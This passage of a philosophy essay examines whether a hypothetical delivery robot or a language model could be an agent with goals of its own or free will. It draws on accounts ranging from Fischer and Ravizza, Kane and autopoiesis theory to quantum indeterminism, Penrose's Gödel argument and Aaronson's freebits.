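John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave history a larger role in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. They argued that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. The process can be deterministic. To test whether it responds to reasons, we imagine the person using the same process but facing different reasons, and ask whether they would recognise those reasons in an intelligible pattern and act differently in at least some cases.

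The robot's planner responds to some reasons. If a road closes, it picks another, and if the battery runs low, it heads for the charging point. But Fischer and Ravizza also require some sensitivity to moral reasons. If an injured cyclist were lying on the flat road, the planner might register only an obstacle and calculate the delay. To meet their requirement, it would have to treat the cyclist's need for help as a reason to stop, even if this made the parcel late. A rule to stop for cyclists would cover this case but not someone trapped under a fallen branch, so a programmer would have to give the robot something more general.

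It must also make the process its own by taking responsibility for it. According to Fischer and Ravizza, children do this as they learn that their choices have effects and that others can fairly praise or blame them for those choices. This view of themselves must rest on appropriate evidence, a requirement meant to stop a manipulator from implanting it. Sally therefore hasn't taken responsibility for her new way of reasoning when she wakes up. Ernie may have, because he grew up in the ordinary way.

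A robot could go through something similar over a year of deliveries. It might learn that its shortcuts frighten people, connect their complaints with its own choices, and begin to treat those complaints as reasons to choose differently. A line in its code that reads "I am responsible" wouldn't count. It is less clear whether a machine could accept that others may fairly blame it, since some philosophers think blame makes no sense for a being that can't feel guilt. But this account of responsibility requires more than having goals of one's own. A toddler who wants a biscuit has a goal of her own long before she accepts that anyone may fairly blame her for taking it.

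### Being the ultimate source

Robert Kane, a libertarian, thinks none of this is enough. He introduced the term "covert nonconstraining control" for cases in which people do exactly what they want because someone has secretly arranged for them to want it. To rule out such cases, he requires *ultimate responsibility*, which means that the agent must also be at least partly responsible for anything that was sufficient to produce the action.

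Suppose an honest woman finds a wallet, and her character guarantees that she returns it. On Kane's view, she is ultimately responsible for returning it only if some of her earlier choices helped to make her honest. If her character at the time guaranteed those choices, she must be partly responsible for that character too. The series would go back for ever unless it started with choices that nothing earlier had settled, which Kane calls self-forming actions. In his main example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees someone being attacked in an alley and is torn between stopping to help and hurrying on. Whichever she does, she was trying to do it for reasons of her own.

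The delivery robot can't meet this requirement. The sufficient causes of its turn on to the flat road go back to its factory, before there was a robot to be responsible for anything. A random number generator wouldn't help by itself. Courtenage points out that designers would have chosen to include it, and that a machine doesn't intend whatever the generator selects. De Marco and Cyr describe a variation on Sally's case in which it is a matter of chance whether the woman kills one neighbour, kills another or passes out. If she isn't responsible either, chance alone doesn't make an implanted goal one's own. To satisfy Kane, a machine would need conflicting goals and real indeterminism in how it resolved the conflict.

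People may not meet the requirement either. They would need indeterminism in their brains at the moments when they were torn, and nobody has shown that this happens. Even the businesswoman's first self-forming action was a choice between motives she hadn't chosen. In another paper, Mickelson suggests that Ernie lacks free will because he didn't create himself in the way that freedom requires, not because the laws of nature are deterministic. If that explanation is right, nobody has free will, whatever the laws are like. Kane requires less than complete self-creation, so he can avoid that conclusion. But he can't exclude the robot just because others gave it its first goals, since the businesswoman's first goals also came from others.

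## Does an agent have to be a living thing?

The businesswoman's goals trace back to some that no other person gave her. She was hungry before anyone could teach her anything, and her cells were keeping themselves alive before she had a brain. Some biologists and philosophers think that all agency begins with this kind of self-maintenance. In their view, the delivery robot has no goals of its own because it doesn't have to keep itself in existence, and a better planner wouldn't change that.

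### A cell that makes itself

The usual example is a single cell living on its own. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, describes three processes that keep such a cell going. (This is Johannes Jaeger, not the Jäger who criticised List and Menzies.)

1. Metabolism makes the cell's large molecules, including its proteins and the lipids for its membrane.
2. These molecules fold into their working shapes and assemble into larger structures, such as the membrane itself. They can do this only if the fluid inside the cell has the right composition.
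3. Proteins in the membrane maintain that composition by letting nutrients in and waste out.

In a cell, metabolism, protein folding and control of what enters and leaves could not continue for long without each other. Metabolism needs enzymes, which are folded proteins, and the cell needs a membrane to control what enters and leaves. The cell takes in food from outside, but it makes the enzymes and the membrane that turn the food into more cell. This self-production is called autopoiesis.

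A candle flame also keeps itself going in a way, since its heat melts the wax that feeds it, but it doesn't make the wick. Jaeger argues that cells do build the structures that steer their own chemistry. He calls these structures constraints because they limit what the chemistry can do, as an enzyme favours one reaction over others. In an organism, each constraint depends on at least one other and helps to produce at least one.

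A cell is also precarious, meaning that it falls apart unless its own activity keeps it going. An active cell that ran out of energy for a month would break down, and feeding it would not bring it back. If the robot's battery runs flat, it can stand in the depot for a month and work as before once someone charges it.

This is how survival is supposed to become a goal that nobody assigned. The cell exists only while its activity continues, so some of its actions help it survive and others endanger it. Swimming towards sugar is a success for a bacterium and swimming into poison is a failure, whether or not anyone is watching. Jaeger describes continuing to exist as an organism's primary goal, and says that "nobody told it to do so". Finding sugar is a further goal that serves the first. The robot also heads for a charging point when its battery runs low, but only because engineers decided that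 it should.

One could object that this describes what keeps a bacterium in existence, not anything it aims at. A flame goes out without oxygen, but it doesn't aim at oxygen. The best reply is that the bacterium, unlike the flame, changes direction in ways that help it survive. That is a real difference, but it means that part of the case for calling survival a goal rests on how the bacterium regulates its behaviour, and machines can regulate their behaviour too.

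### Three conditions for agency

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde based a definition of agency on this picture of life. They started from the everyday idea that an agent does something by itself, in some environment, according to certain goals or norms, and drew three conditions from it.

- **Individuality.** An agent must mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues think people usually call a robot an agent because its parts hold together and the whole does something its designer finds useful. A cell, by contrast, makes its own boundary.
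- **Interactional asymmetry.** An agent must be a source of activity and not just undergo what happens to it. A bacterium that swims meets this condition, and one that drifts with the current doesn't. It isn't simply a matter of who supplies the energy, because a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind and still steers with small movements of its wings.
- **Normativity.** An agent must regulate its activity by certain norms. The tremor of someone with Parkinson's disease comes from inside her body, but she isn't regulating it to achieve anything.

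An agent is an autonomous organisation that "adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment" and so helps to sustain itself. Barandiaran and colleagues think even very simple precursors of cells could qualify. They also say that the definition is not restricted to living organisms, and Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that the three conditions don't mention being alive. So even on this account, an agent doesn't strictly have to be a living thing, but it must sustain itself in a way that, so far as we know, only living things can.

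The first condition also suggests a reply to Abel and colleagues, who argued that someone always has to choose an agent's boundary. If that were true of every agent, the person choosing would need someone else to choose hers, and so on without end. The philosopher Hans Jonas concluded that organisms own their identity, whereas artefacts have theirs on loan. The regress seems to show that not every identity can be on loan, but it doesn't rule out agents whose identity is.

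Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the conditions to language models such as those behind ChatGPT. They conclude that a language model fails the first condition because it is neither the product of its own activity nor directly affected by it, and fails the third because it doesn't generate its own norms or goals. It partly fails the second because it is neither the origin nor the sustained source of its interaction with the environment. They describe it as a "library-that-talks", which can carry out purposeful tasks but has no purposes of its own.

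They still think language models are important. They expect people who work with these models to act in new ways that are closer to forming an intention together than to using a tool. For example, a dispatcher who lets a model finish her messages may find that its completions have partly determined what she meant to say.

The delivery robot does a little better than a chatbot. Driving drains its battery and wears down its tyres, so its activity affects it, and it can go on acting all day without a new instruction. But it doesn't make its own battery or tyres. An engineer could probably get it to meet the second condition with better software, but meeting the first would require a very different machine.

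### Three differences between organisms and algorithms

Jaeger sees an even wider gap between algorithms and organisms, arguing that they differ in three ways that together make true agency extremely unlikely in anything like present AI.

The first is that organisms manufacture themselves and algorithms do not. An algorithm therefore has no goal until someone provides one, and it always acts on behalf of a person or an organisation. Jaeger thinks machine learning only makes this harder to see. However broad its training, a language model still has the text-completion task that people gave it. This resembles the argument that borrowed goals are not a program's own, but it adds that organisms are different because their first goal comes from the way they are organised.

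The second difference is that computers separate software from hardware. Engineers designed them this way so that the same machine could run any program. A cell's DNA, sometimes called its program, helps build the machinery that runs it. The cell can read its DNA only with enzymes that the DNA itself specifies, and the resulting proteins must fold correctly, which depends on the state of the whole cell and isn't spelled out in the DNA. The robot's planner did not build the processor it runs on. Adding wheels and cameras leaves software and hardware separate, because engineers also supplied the rules that turn the planner's numbers into movements.

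This difference is real, but it is less clear why agency should depend on it. Jaeger's answer is partly that an algorithm risks nothing, since people can store it, erase it and load it again without affecting how well it works. But fertility clinics store human embryos in liquid nitrogen for years, and nobody thinks that people who began life this way have less of a will. So having been in storage can't rule out agency. Being restorable from a copy might, but that would need a separate argument. A person wouldn't lose the ability to make decisions just because someone had secretly made a perfect copy of her.

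The third difference concerns what Jaeger, following the statistician Leonard Savage, calls small and large worlds. In a small world, every problem has a definite starting point, target and range of possible solutions. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, and they first have to work out what the problem is. Jaeger thinks no algorithm can do this in general. To limit a search to what is relevant, an algorithm would have to find out what is relevant, which would take another search that also needs limits.

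Suppose a burst pipe floods the flat road. If the planner has variables for distance, charge and delay but none for water, it can't take the flood into account. A human courier would see at once that the water mattered, even if nobody had ever mentioned floods to her.

This seems the weakest of the three differences. A bacterium can tell nutrients from poisons because evolution gave it mechanisms for doing so, and it can't detect a new poison that affects none of them. If a mechanism that evolved in advance can solve the problem of relevance for a bacterium, one that engineers trained in advance could presumably solve it for a machine. Computers have also become much better at open-ended tasks. Barandiaran and Almendros agree with Jaeger that language models are not agents, yet they describe how these models challenged critics' long-held view that common sense and open conversation were beyond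 computers. A robot controlled by such a model might well recognise the flood and turn back. Jaeger would say that it was only using correlations in its training data, but it would still have coped with a situation that nobody had defined for it.

### Certain matter or a certain organisation?

Jaeger says the difference between the living and the non-living is "one of organization rather than composition". A cell that died a second ago contains almost exactly the same molecules as it did when alive. The right matter is therefore not enough to make something alive, and on the organisation-based view it isn't strictly necessary either.

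This view is easy to confuse with a substrate-based one because both currently exclude the delivery robot. They would differ on a silicon machine that rebuilt its own parts, and perhaps on xenobots, which are small artificial bodies that researchers build from living cells. Xenobots are made of the right matter, but it is an open question whether a xenobot as a whole produces and maintains the organisation that guides what it does.

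How a system can be organised depends partly on what it is made of, though. A cell can make an enzyme from sugar and other small molecules at room temperature, whereas making a computer chip takes an enormous factory. Jaeger thinks a machine that built its own hardware would need much more flexible materials than we have now. If he is right, silicon's physical properties may make it unsuitable for self-production.

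He is less clear about whether the argument excludes all computers or only present ones. His subtitle claims that artificial "agents" will never be proper agents, and he says the problem affects anything that runs on a digital computer with a stored program. But he also suggests that real artificial agency would require new architectures and materials, and predicts that if artificial general intelligence ever arrives, it will come from a biological laboratory. These claims are consistent if "computer" means a machine that keeps its software separate from its hardware. In that case, the argument excludes all computers, present and future, but not all artificial systems.

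Jaeger accepts that programs can imitate autopoiesis, or self-production. John von Neumann designed patterns that copy themselves on a grid of simple cells, and later researchers wrote systems of rules that change their own rules. Jaeger sees no obvious reason why such simulations couldn't capture the way living systems work, but then cites mathematical arguments by Robert Rosen and others that they must always leave something out. His case doesn't depend on those arguments. However good the simulation, the computer doesn't fall apart when the simulated cell dies, so the comparison with a simulated storm is somewhat persuasive here.

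A functionalist can accept much of this. Self-production is a pattern of causes and effects, so a functionalist can require it and still hold that agency depends on a system's organisation rather than its material. This requirement conflicts only with the stronger claim that agency is just information processing, which the right software could provide on any machine.

### A demanding theory that allows any material

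López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, describe their theory as "substrate-neutral but organizationally demanding". They distinguish four conditions that people often run together:

| Condition | What the system has to do | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Produce and maintain the constraints it needs to go on existing, while exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings | A flame or a whirlpool |
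| Goal-directedness | Tend towards states in which it can survive | A machine whose target comes from a designer |
| Agency | Use processes that it maintains itself to adjust its behaviour to what may happen in future | A thermostat with a fixed sensor and target |
| Open-endedness | Change what it can sense, do or treat as relevant | A program that only adjusts the numbers in a fixed model |

A system can have something like one of these conditions without the others, so they are not stages that every system must go through in order. The delivery robot, for example, predicts how much charge the hill would use before it sets off. But technicians maintain the sensors and circuits that make the prediction possible, so the robot has foresight without autonomy, and López-Díaz and Gershenson would not call it an agent.

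They criticise the 2009 definition as too permissive because flames, hurricanes and thermostats can also show stable or recurrent behaviour. That seems a little unfair, since Barandiaran and colleagues required an agent to produce its own individuality, which a thermostat doesn't do. Their new emphasis on foresight is more useful. On the new account, a system that only recovers from disturbances after they happen is goal-directed but not yet an agent.

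López-Díaz and Gershenson conclude that a language model on its own is not autonomous. It doesn't build or maintain its hardware, power supply, training process, sensors or means of acting, and it has no standards of survival that come from its own organisation. But they say this doesn't make artificial agency impossible. A language model could become part of a larger physical system that maintained its own sensors and controls and rebuilt the structures it needed to continue. The agent would then be the whole system, not the model, as on List's account.

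They also propose ways to test for self-maintenance. An experimenter could disable a part and see whether the system restores it, replaces it or finds a way round the loss. One of their suggested measures, the Semantic Closure Index, concerns the parts that connect signals to what a system does. Slightly simplified, it is

SCI = Σ W<sub>i</sub>M<sub>i</sub>F<sub>i</sub> / Σ W<sub>i</sub>.

W<sub>i</sub> is how much part i matters to the system's survival. M<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the system maintains the part and 0 if something else does. F<sub>i</sub> is 1 if disturbing the part disrupts the system's sensing or control, and 0 otherwise.

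Suppose the robot needs its battery sensor, camera and motor controller, which have weights of 5, 3 and 2. If technicians maintain all three, the robot scores 0. If it could rebuild its own battery sensor, it would score 5/10, or 0.5. López-Díaz and Gershenson stress that nobody has fully validated this measure and that a high score isn't enough for agency.

The score also depends on what we count as part of the system. If we include the technicians, most of the maintenance becomes internal. The delivery company replaces worn-out robots, hires new staff when people leave, and earns the money to do both. So the company may count as more self-maintaining than any of its robots. López-Díaz and Gershenson warn against inferring agency from an institution's complexity, and a case for the company's agency would have to show which of its structures it regenerates. Still, it would be surprising if,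 under a theory based on the biology of cells, a company qualified as an agent before its most sophisticated machine did.

### Machines that can die

Some researchers have tried to give machines something to lose without first building machines that make themselves. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, built what they call an Embodied Mortal Agent, which has a body whose health can decline and run out. It interacts with a partner who may or may not protect it. The agent learns how different ways of speaking affect the partner's willingness to help, and chooses what to say by predicting how the partner will respond and how that will affect the agent's health and remaining life.

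In controlled experiments, what the agent said depended on the state of its body and its history with the partner, and it adapted to particular partners. If damage carried over between encounters, the agent's words affected its own future. If the experimenters reset the body instead, its words still influenced the partner but no longer affected how long the agent could continue.

Chen and Chen count an artificial system as precarious only if it regulates conditions it needs in order to continue, those conditions can fail, and changes in its prospects affect its behavior. One simulated robot learned words for its hunger and thirst, but they don't consider it fully precarious because it could continue even if these needs went unmet. They do count a simulation called DECIDE-SIM. Its four agents, which are built on language models, lose power every turn, can negotiate for more, and shut down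 permanently at zero.

These systems reproduce one effect of precariousness, since an agent's actions affect whether it can act later. But they don't reproduce what made the cell's goal seem special. A programmer decided that an agent shuts down at zero and could easily remove that rule, whereas a starving cell falls apart without any rule. The agent keeps a quantity from running out, but it doesn't make its own parts as a cell does. Its designers also assigned it the goal of staying alive by building it to value its health.

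It may not matter much to a functionalist that the body is simulated. Chen and Chen say a simulated body is good enough if its states play the right causal roles, which is itself a functionalist standard. Someone who requires real self-production will reject that standard, and the experiments can't settle which of them is right.

Reproduction is another feature of life that researchers have tried to copy. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) found that small language models can in principle replicate and evolve under selection, although a large one can't yet feasibly replicate by teaching its offspring. This bears more on whether such models are alive in a Darwinian sense than on whether they are agents. A mule is an agent even though it almost certainly can't reproduce. Conversely, López-Díaz and Gershenson discuss artificial chemical bubbles that grow and multiply but show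 no sign of adjusting their behavior to future conditions.

Hintze also answers the objection that a language model can't sustain itself because it depends on machines it doesn't make. No organism sustains itself entirely. People have to get certain amino acids from food because their bodies can't make them, and a virus relies on its host for almost everything. So self-production can't mean making every part from scratch.

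Suppose the delivery company goes bankrupt and abandons its robot on the street. To keep running, the robot has to earn its own electricity, choose routes that spare its worn motor, and print its own tyres. The danger it faces would be real, unlike the danger to an agent whose death exists only in code. It would still have to buy its chips, just as we have to get some amino acids from food. Chips are far more complicated than amino acids and handle most of what the robot does, but this seems to be a difference of degree. It's hard to say how much a machine would have to make for itself before its survival became its own goal.

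### Do all goals come from staying alive?

A functionalist can accept the organisation-based account of cells, on which organisms have goals because they have to keep themselves alive. This may explain how goals first appeared on Earth, but the functionalist can still deny that every goal must arise in the same way. Similarly, the earliest known writing seems mostly to have recorded goods such as grain and beer, but love letters are writing too. To show that the robot has no goals, one would have to show that self-preservation is part of what a goal *is*, and not just the origin of the first goals.

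Jaeger says that "natural agency" requires a drive towards self-preservation. That may be true, but he introduced the term for the kind of agency that organisms have because they make themselves. It doesn't follow that a machine can't act on states that work as beliefs and desires, which is what intentional agency requires. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about words, but not all of it, because Jaeger also predicts that no language model will ever set its own goals. Further research could test that prediction if both sides could agree on what would count as a model setting its own goals.

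Many human goals have little to do with survival, and some conflict with it. A hunger striker, for example, refuses food for a political cause. Her aim guides her daily actions and plans, even though it works against survival, which is supposed to be an organism's most basic goal. Jaeger acknowledges in a footnote that organisms sometimes sacrifice themselves. He explains most cases by the benefit to offspring or other members of the species, and treats human suicide as an exception that takes considerable effort to bring about. But a hunger striker may be childless and acting for strangers. If her aim is a real goal because of the role it plays in her life, then serving survival isn't what makes something a goal.

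A defender of the organisation-based view can reasonably reply that refusing food is a sacrifice only because the hunger striker needs food, and that her cause can matter to her only because she is the sort of being to which things can matter. The robot, on this view, gives up nothing when it takes the long route. Not every goal has to be about survival on this version of the view, but nothing can have goals unless its own existence is at stake.

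This is harder to answer, partly because "matter" can mean several things. If it means that something affects what an agent decides and how hard it tries, a parcel can matter to a robot. If it means that the agent feels something about the outcome, the robot needs consciousness, not self-production. And if it means that the agent's existence depends on the outcome, many things that matter deeply to people don't matter in this sense. The hunger striker's cause, for example, may matter more to her than her own survival.

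People's goals also seem to remain their own when others take over the work of keeping them alive. A hospital patient may depend on a ventilator, a dialysis machine and a feeding tube, and still decide to leave her house to her niece. Her cells still make their own enzymes and membranes, but it is unclear why that should determine whether the decision is hers.

The organisation-based view is right that the delivery robot's goal is less its own than a bacterium's is. An engineer can replace the address in the robot's memory, and it will pursue the new target as readily as the old one. Nobody could replace a bacterium's goal of maintaining itself, because a bacterium that stopped doing so would soon no longer be a bacterium. When a goal is this central to a system, there is much more reason to call it the system's own. But a person's goals can also be central, because so much else in the person's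 life depends on them. A mother's goal of caring for her child, for example, could not easily be replaced. If a robot's aims, memories and plans had come to depend on one another over many years, its goals might be just as hard to replace, even if it had never made any of its own parts.

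## Does free will need physical properties that digital hardware lacks?

Some philosophers and scientists think a robot running on digital chips would lack free will, even if its aims had grown together over many years, because brains can do something physical that such chips can't. Libertarians usually point to chance, since each step of an ordinary program follows from the one before. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks brains do things that no program could do. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has explored the possibility that brains, unlike programs, can never be copied exactly.

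### Chance in the brain

According to Goff in *Does Quantum Mechanics allow for Free Will?*, the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell holds that there is no free will if the laws of physics are deterministic, but that there is room for it if they are indeterministic. Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025) reject determinism in the subtitle of *Reframing the Free Will Debate*, "The Universe is Not Deterministic".

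There is good evidence that some physical events happen by chance. List gives an example in LSE's *The naturalistic case for free will part 3* (2019). When a photon hits a half-transparent mirror, it has a 50 per cent chance of passing through, and even the whole past history of the universe doesn't seem to settle whether it will. There is also evidence against an undiscovered cause. Aaronson explains in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that experiments since the 1980s have found correlations between distant particles that no hidden local cause could produce, unless the universe is arranged in a way that misleads us.

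Random quantum events don't guarantee random decisions, because tiny fluctuations might cancel out before they affect anything a person does. Hills (2019), in *Neurocognitive free will*, describes several kinds of noise in the brain, such as the random opening and closing of the channels that let charged atoms into a neuron. "Random" here may only mean unpredictable, like the order of a shuffled pack of cards. Hills thinks we can't yet rule out that brains amplify quantum events. If they do, two brains with identical wiring could eventually make different decisions in identical circumstances.

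Organisms use unpredictability. The bacterium *E. coli* picks a new direction at random when its surroundings get worse, and a cockroach is harder to catch because it varies its escape route. Azadi, in *Naturalizing Free Will*, argues that living things have evolved to harness real indeterminacy, and that current robots may lack this openness because they often run through discrete steps laid down in advance. But a cockroach only has to be unpredictable to its pursuer. Hills points out that it would need real indeterminacy only if the pursuer could calculate every deterministic future. The cockroach's success is therefore weak evidence that its nervous system uses anything more than ordinary noise.

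### Turing's roulette wheel

Turing discussed whether a machine could have the same advantage in a BBC Radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951). At 19, he had written in a letter, which Aaronson quotes, that the will can determine what atoms do in at least a small part of the brain. By 1951 he was defending the view that a digital computer could behave like a brain, but he recognised that this seems to involve free will, while a programmed computer's behaviour is completely determined.

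Turing suggested that our feeling of free will may be an illusion, or that we may have free will but our behaviour can't reveal it. In the second case, even a perfect imitation of a person would be a "mere sham". He didn't know how anyone could decide between these possibilities, but he thought a machine that imitated a brain would have to *appear* to have free will in either case. To create that appearance, he suggested making its behaviour depend on a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. He added that this wasn't necessary, because it's easy to design a machine that seems random to anyone who doesn't know how it works.

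The delivery company could take up Turing's suggestion by giving the robot a Geiger counter next to a speck of radium. Whenever the two roads scored almost equally, as they did when the robot had 18 per cent charge, it would take the hill if the counter clicked in the next half-second. Nothing in the robot's past would then settle which road it took. The radium isn't digital hardware, but neither is the battery sensor. If computers lacked only indeterminism, an engineer could easily supply it.

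Aaronson asks what would happen if someone replaced the radium in such a robot with a program that produced numbers with the same statistics. He finds it hard to believe that this would take away the robot's free will. A libertarian can reply that the robot never had free will, because indeterminism is only one of the conditions for it. That reply is consistent, but it implies that a machine that met all the other conditions would gain or lose free will when someone changed its source of random numbers, even if the change made no difference to how it weighed its options.

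### The luck objection

Relying on chance has a more serious problem. Two robots with the same memories, goals and estimates could stand at identical junctions. If one robot's Geiger counter clicks and the other's doesn't, one robot climbs the hill while the other takes the flat road. Nothing about the robots explains the difference, so it seems to be luck, and an agent doesn't control what happens by luck.

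If a courier's choice between two roads is undetermined until she makes it, someone with exactly the same past, character and reasons could have chosen the other road. It's hard to see how she controlled which one she chose. Philosophers call this the luck objection, and it applies to people as much as to computers.

The objection has most force if chance comes after the decision. If every click jerked the robot's wheels to the right, it would have less control than before. But chance that comes earlier can reduce control less. Kane's businesswoman had her own reasons for both options. Similarly, the Geiger counter only determines which road the robot takes among those the planner has already rated about equally good, so the robot doesn't do anything that conflicts with its goals.

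This shows that chance needn't destroy control, but not the much stronger claim that free will requires indeterminism. A robot that broke ties with a fixed list of numbers would have the same two roads and the same reasons for taking each. *The Disutility of Indeterminism* makes a similar criticism of Henry Potter and Mitchell's reply to the luck objection. It praises several of their arguments but finds nothing in them to show that an open future makes agents more responsible. It says that, on their own account, control emerges only where something constrains the lower-level indeterminism.

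Hills thinks the source of the noise matters less than what controls how much of it is used. When people try to say numbers in a random order, their sequences become more predictable if they are also doing a demanding memory task. This suggests that being unpredictable takes effort and that people have some control over it. But a program can adjust its own randomness too. The delivery robot might vary its routes more after thieves had learned them, and less when crossing a narrow bridge.

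Mitchell (2025), in *Undetermined*, makes a related point against the biologist Robert Sapolsky, who thinks our cognitive systems work like a preset algorithm that gives one inevitable answer in every situation. Mitchell replies that we "tune the algorithm" as we go, because nobody could have set it in advance for entirely new situations. That seems true of people, but a program that learns also changes how it will respond to new situations. If Mitchell's point is only that we adjust how we decide, it doesn't distinguish brains from computers. If the adjustments must themselves be undetermined, the luck objection applies to them too.

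### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Even with a Geiger counter, the robot would still be following a program, and there are things that no program can do. Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A few years earlier, Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that human minds can go beyond any such rules, and Penrose later developed the idea. As Aaronson presents it, the argument goes roughly like this:

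1. Suppose a machine, M, judges mathematical statements. It sometimes says "I don't know", but it never makes a mistake.
2. From M's code, we can construct a mathematical statement S<sub>M</sub> that amounts to "M will never affirm this statement".
3. If M affirmed S<sub>M</sub>, then S<sub>M</sub> would be false, and M would have made a mistake. So M never affirms it.
4. That is exactly what S<sub>M</sub> says, so S<sub>M</sub> is true, and we can see that it is.
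5. We can therefore see a truth that M can't affirm. The same goes for every such machine, so none of them can do everything that a human mind can.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that M never makes a mistake. We can see that S<sub>M</sub> is true if M is reliable, but a suitable machine could work that out too. To conclude that S<sub>M</sub> is in fact true, we would have to know that M is reliable. If M is supposed to reason as well as we do, this is like showing that our own mathematical reasoning is consistent, which nobody has done. Gödel proved that a consistent formal system of the relevant kind can't prove its own consistency, so humans and machines seem to be in the same position here. Human mathematicians also make mistakes, so it is odd to compare them with a machine that never does.

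Aaronson mentions another reply, based on the sentence "Penrose will never affirm this statement". Penrose can't affirm it without contradicting himself, but anyone else can see that it's true, and so could a computer program. Nobody would infer that the program has a general kind of insight that Penrose lacks. Turing considered the objection based on Gödel's theorem in 1950 and didn't think it proved that human intellect was superior to machines.

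Penrose's argument also requires a physical process in the brain that no program could simulate. He and Stuart Hameroff proposed that microtubules, which are part of a cell's internal skeleton, respond to effects that a future theory of quantum gravity will describe. Aaronson finds this implausible because the delicate quantum states involved would almost certainly break down too quickly in a warm, wet brain, and because microtubules are common in cells that have nothing to do with thinking. He also sees no reason to expect any physical law to let us solve problems that computers can't.

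Even if Penrose were right, it isn't clear what this would have to do with free will. Aaronson finds it strange that Penrose says almost nothing about the subject. A courier who chooses the flat road because her bicycle has a weak battery isn't doing anything a program couldn't do. A process can also be uncomputable and deterministic, if each state fixes the next by a rule that no program can follow. A brain that worked this way would surpass every computer at some mathematical tasks, but a libertarian would still say that it had no free will.

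### Could anyone copy a brain?

Aaronson thinks a simpler way to show that a machine is an automaton is to get its code and check that its responses match those predicted from the code. The delivery company could easily do this by saving the robot's memory tonight, running a copy through tomorrow's likely conditions, then resetting the copy and running it again. Nobody can do anything like this with a courier. Aaronson asks whether technology will eventually remove this difference or whether the laws of physics guarantee it.

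Aaronson uses "freedom" to mean a strong kind of unpredictability, which he thinks is necessary but not sufficient for free will. Radium doesn't provide it, because physicists can calculate the exact probability that an atom will decay in the next hour. He is looking for what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where people can't even agree on the probabilities. Most people would agree that there is a 50 per cent chance that the last digit of the Dow Jones average will be even three weeks from now, but they wouldn't agree on the chance that humans will make contact with extraterrestrials in the next 500 years.

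One possible source of such uncertainty is the state of the universe at the Big Bang. Measuring an unknown quantum state reveals only part of the information in it and generally destroys the rest. We can't get around this by copying the state first, because the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics rules out any procedure that takes a system in an arbitrary unknown quantum state and produces two systems in that state. So if a quantum state had survived from the early universe without leaving any readable trace, nobody could find out in advance exactly what it was.

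Aaronson calls the smallest units of this kind "freebits", and describes how one might affect a decision. A photon hits someone's brain, and an electron absorbs it. This slightly shifts a few molecules near a channel in a neuron, which opens the channel and makes the neuron fire when it otherwise wouldn't have. Other neurons then fire, and the person takes a different road. The weather is also sensitive to small changes, but Aaronson expects that a butterfly would hardly alter the *probability* of a storm, whereas pushing one critical neuron over its threshold might change the probabilities in a brain a great deal.

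He remains sceptical of this picture, and claims only that it isn't obviously absurd and that evidence could refute it. Any of the following would do so:

- **Prediction.** A machine learns to predict people as accurately as astronomers predict comets, or gives odds on their choices as accurate as those for radioactive decay.
- **Slow effects.** Quantum events turn out to take far too long to affect decisions. Aaronson thinks a delay of ten seconds would be fine, but not a year.
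- **Ordinary sources.** Every relevant quantum state turns out to have come from something that we could have measured without disturbing it. If the photons came from a laser in the next room, for instance, we could predict their behaviour by examining the laser.
- **A complete cosmology.** Physicists find a simple description of the universe's initial state and can use it to calculate the probabilities of events here.

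The brain-imaging experiments that Aaronson discussed in 2013 did not come close to the first of these. They predicted choices better than chance, but only in limited settings and over short periods.

### Does copying matter?

If Aaronson's picture is right, it is physically impossible to copy a courier's brain exactly, but easy to copy the robot's memory. That difference alone does not show that the courier has free will and the robot lacks it. In a comment on Aaronson's blog post *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, Vanessa Kosoy says she finds it odd to connect human specialness with being unclonable and unpredictable.

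Aaronson describes what he considers the most serious objection to his own view. A computer that can hold a conversation as well as a person is connected to a box with a gerbil running around in it. The computer uses the gerbil's movements to choose between options it rates about equally. If those movements are unpredictable in the right way, the computer has both intelligence and Aaronson's kind of freedom. It loses that freedom if someone unplugs the box, even though the gerbil never understood what it was doing.

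Aaronson replies that the gerbil is easy to detach. We could swap it for another gerbil, or remove it, and the computer would still run the same program, so the gerbil is best thought of as part of the computer's surroundings. In a brain, it may be impossible to remove the source of unpredictability without damaging the thinking as well. Brains and computers could therefore differ in how closely the noise and the thinking are connected, but that doesn't explain why the noise should give anyone more control. If an engineer soldered the robot's Geiger counter in so firmly that removing it would ruin the planner, the robot wouldn't become any better at choosing its route.

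Aaronson's view appeals partly because a machine that could predict all our choices would seem to leave us nothing to decide. He asks why we would still ascribe free will to someone such a machine could predict. But he also says that a perfect predictor of a person can't be distinguished from a second copy of that person. If so, the machine predicts that the courier will take the flat road by doing what she does, including weighing up the hill and her battery, so it seems more natural to say that the decision happened twice than that it never happened.

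Whether a system can be copied may matter a great deal for other reasons. Aaronson thinks destroying the last copy of an intelligent program would be as bad as murder, whereas deleting one of many copies would be more like damaging property. If being unclonable were necessary for free will, that would count against digital hardware but not against machines in general. Research on protecting quantum software from copying suggests that, at least in special cases, people could build a device that interacts with its surroundings while hiding the information needed to predict it.

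### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

So far the functionalist has only been answering objections. The main positive argument for functionalism starts with a being that nearly everyone accepts as an agent. It imagines a courier whose surgeon replaces her neurons with electronic parts:

1. The surgeon replaces one neuron with a device that would send out the same signals as the neuron in response to any signals it might receive.
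2. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so the rest of the brain works as before. The courier decides and moves just as she would have done.
3. The surgeon does the same for the next neuron, and continues until none are left.
4. The courier's actions still depend on her beliefs, desires and intentions in the same way. If she controlled what she did before the operation, she still does.
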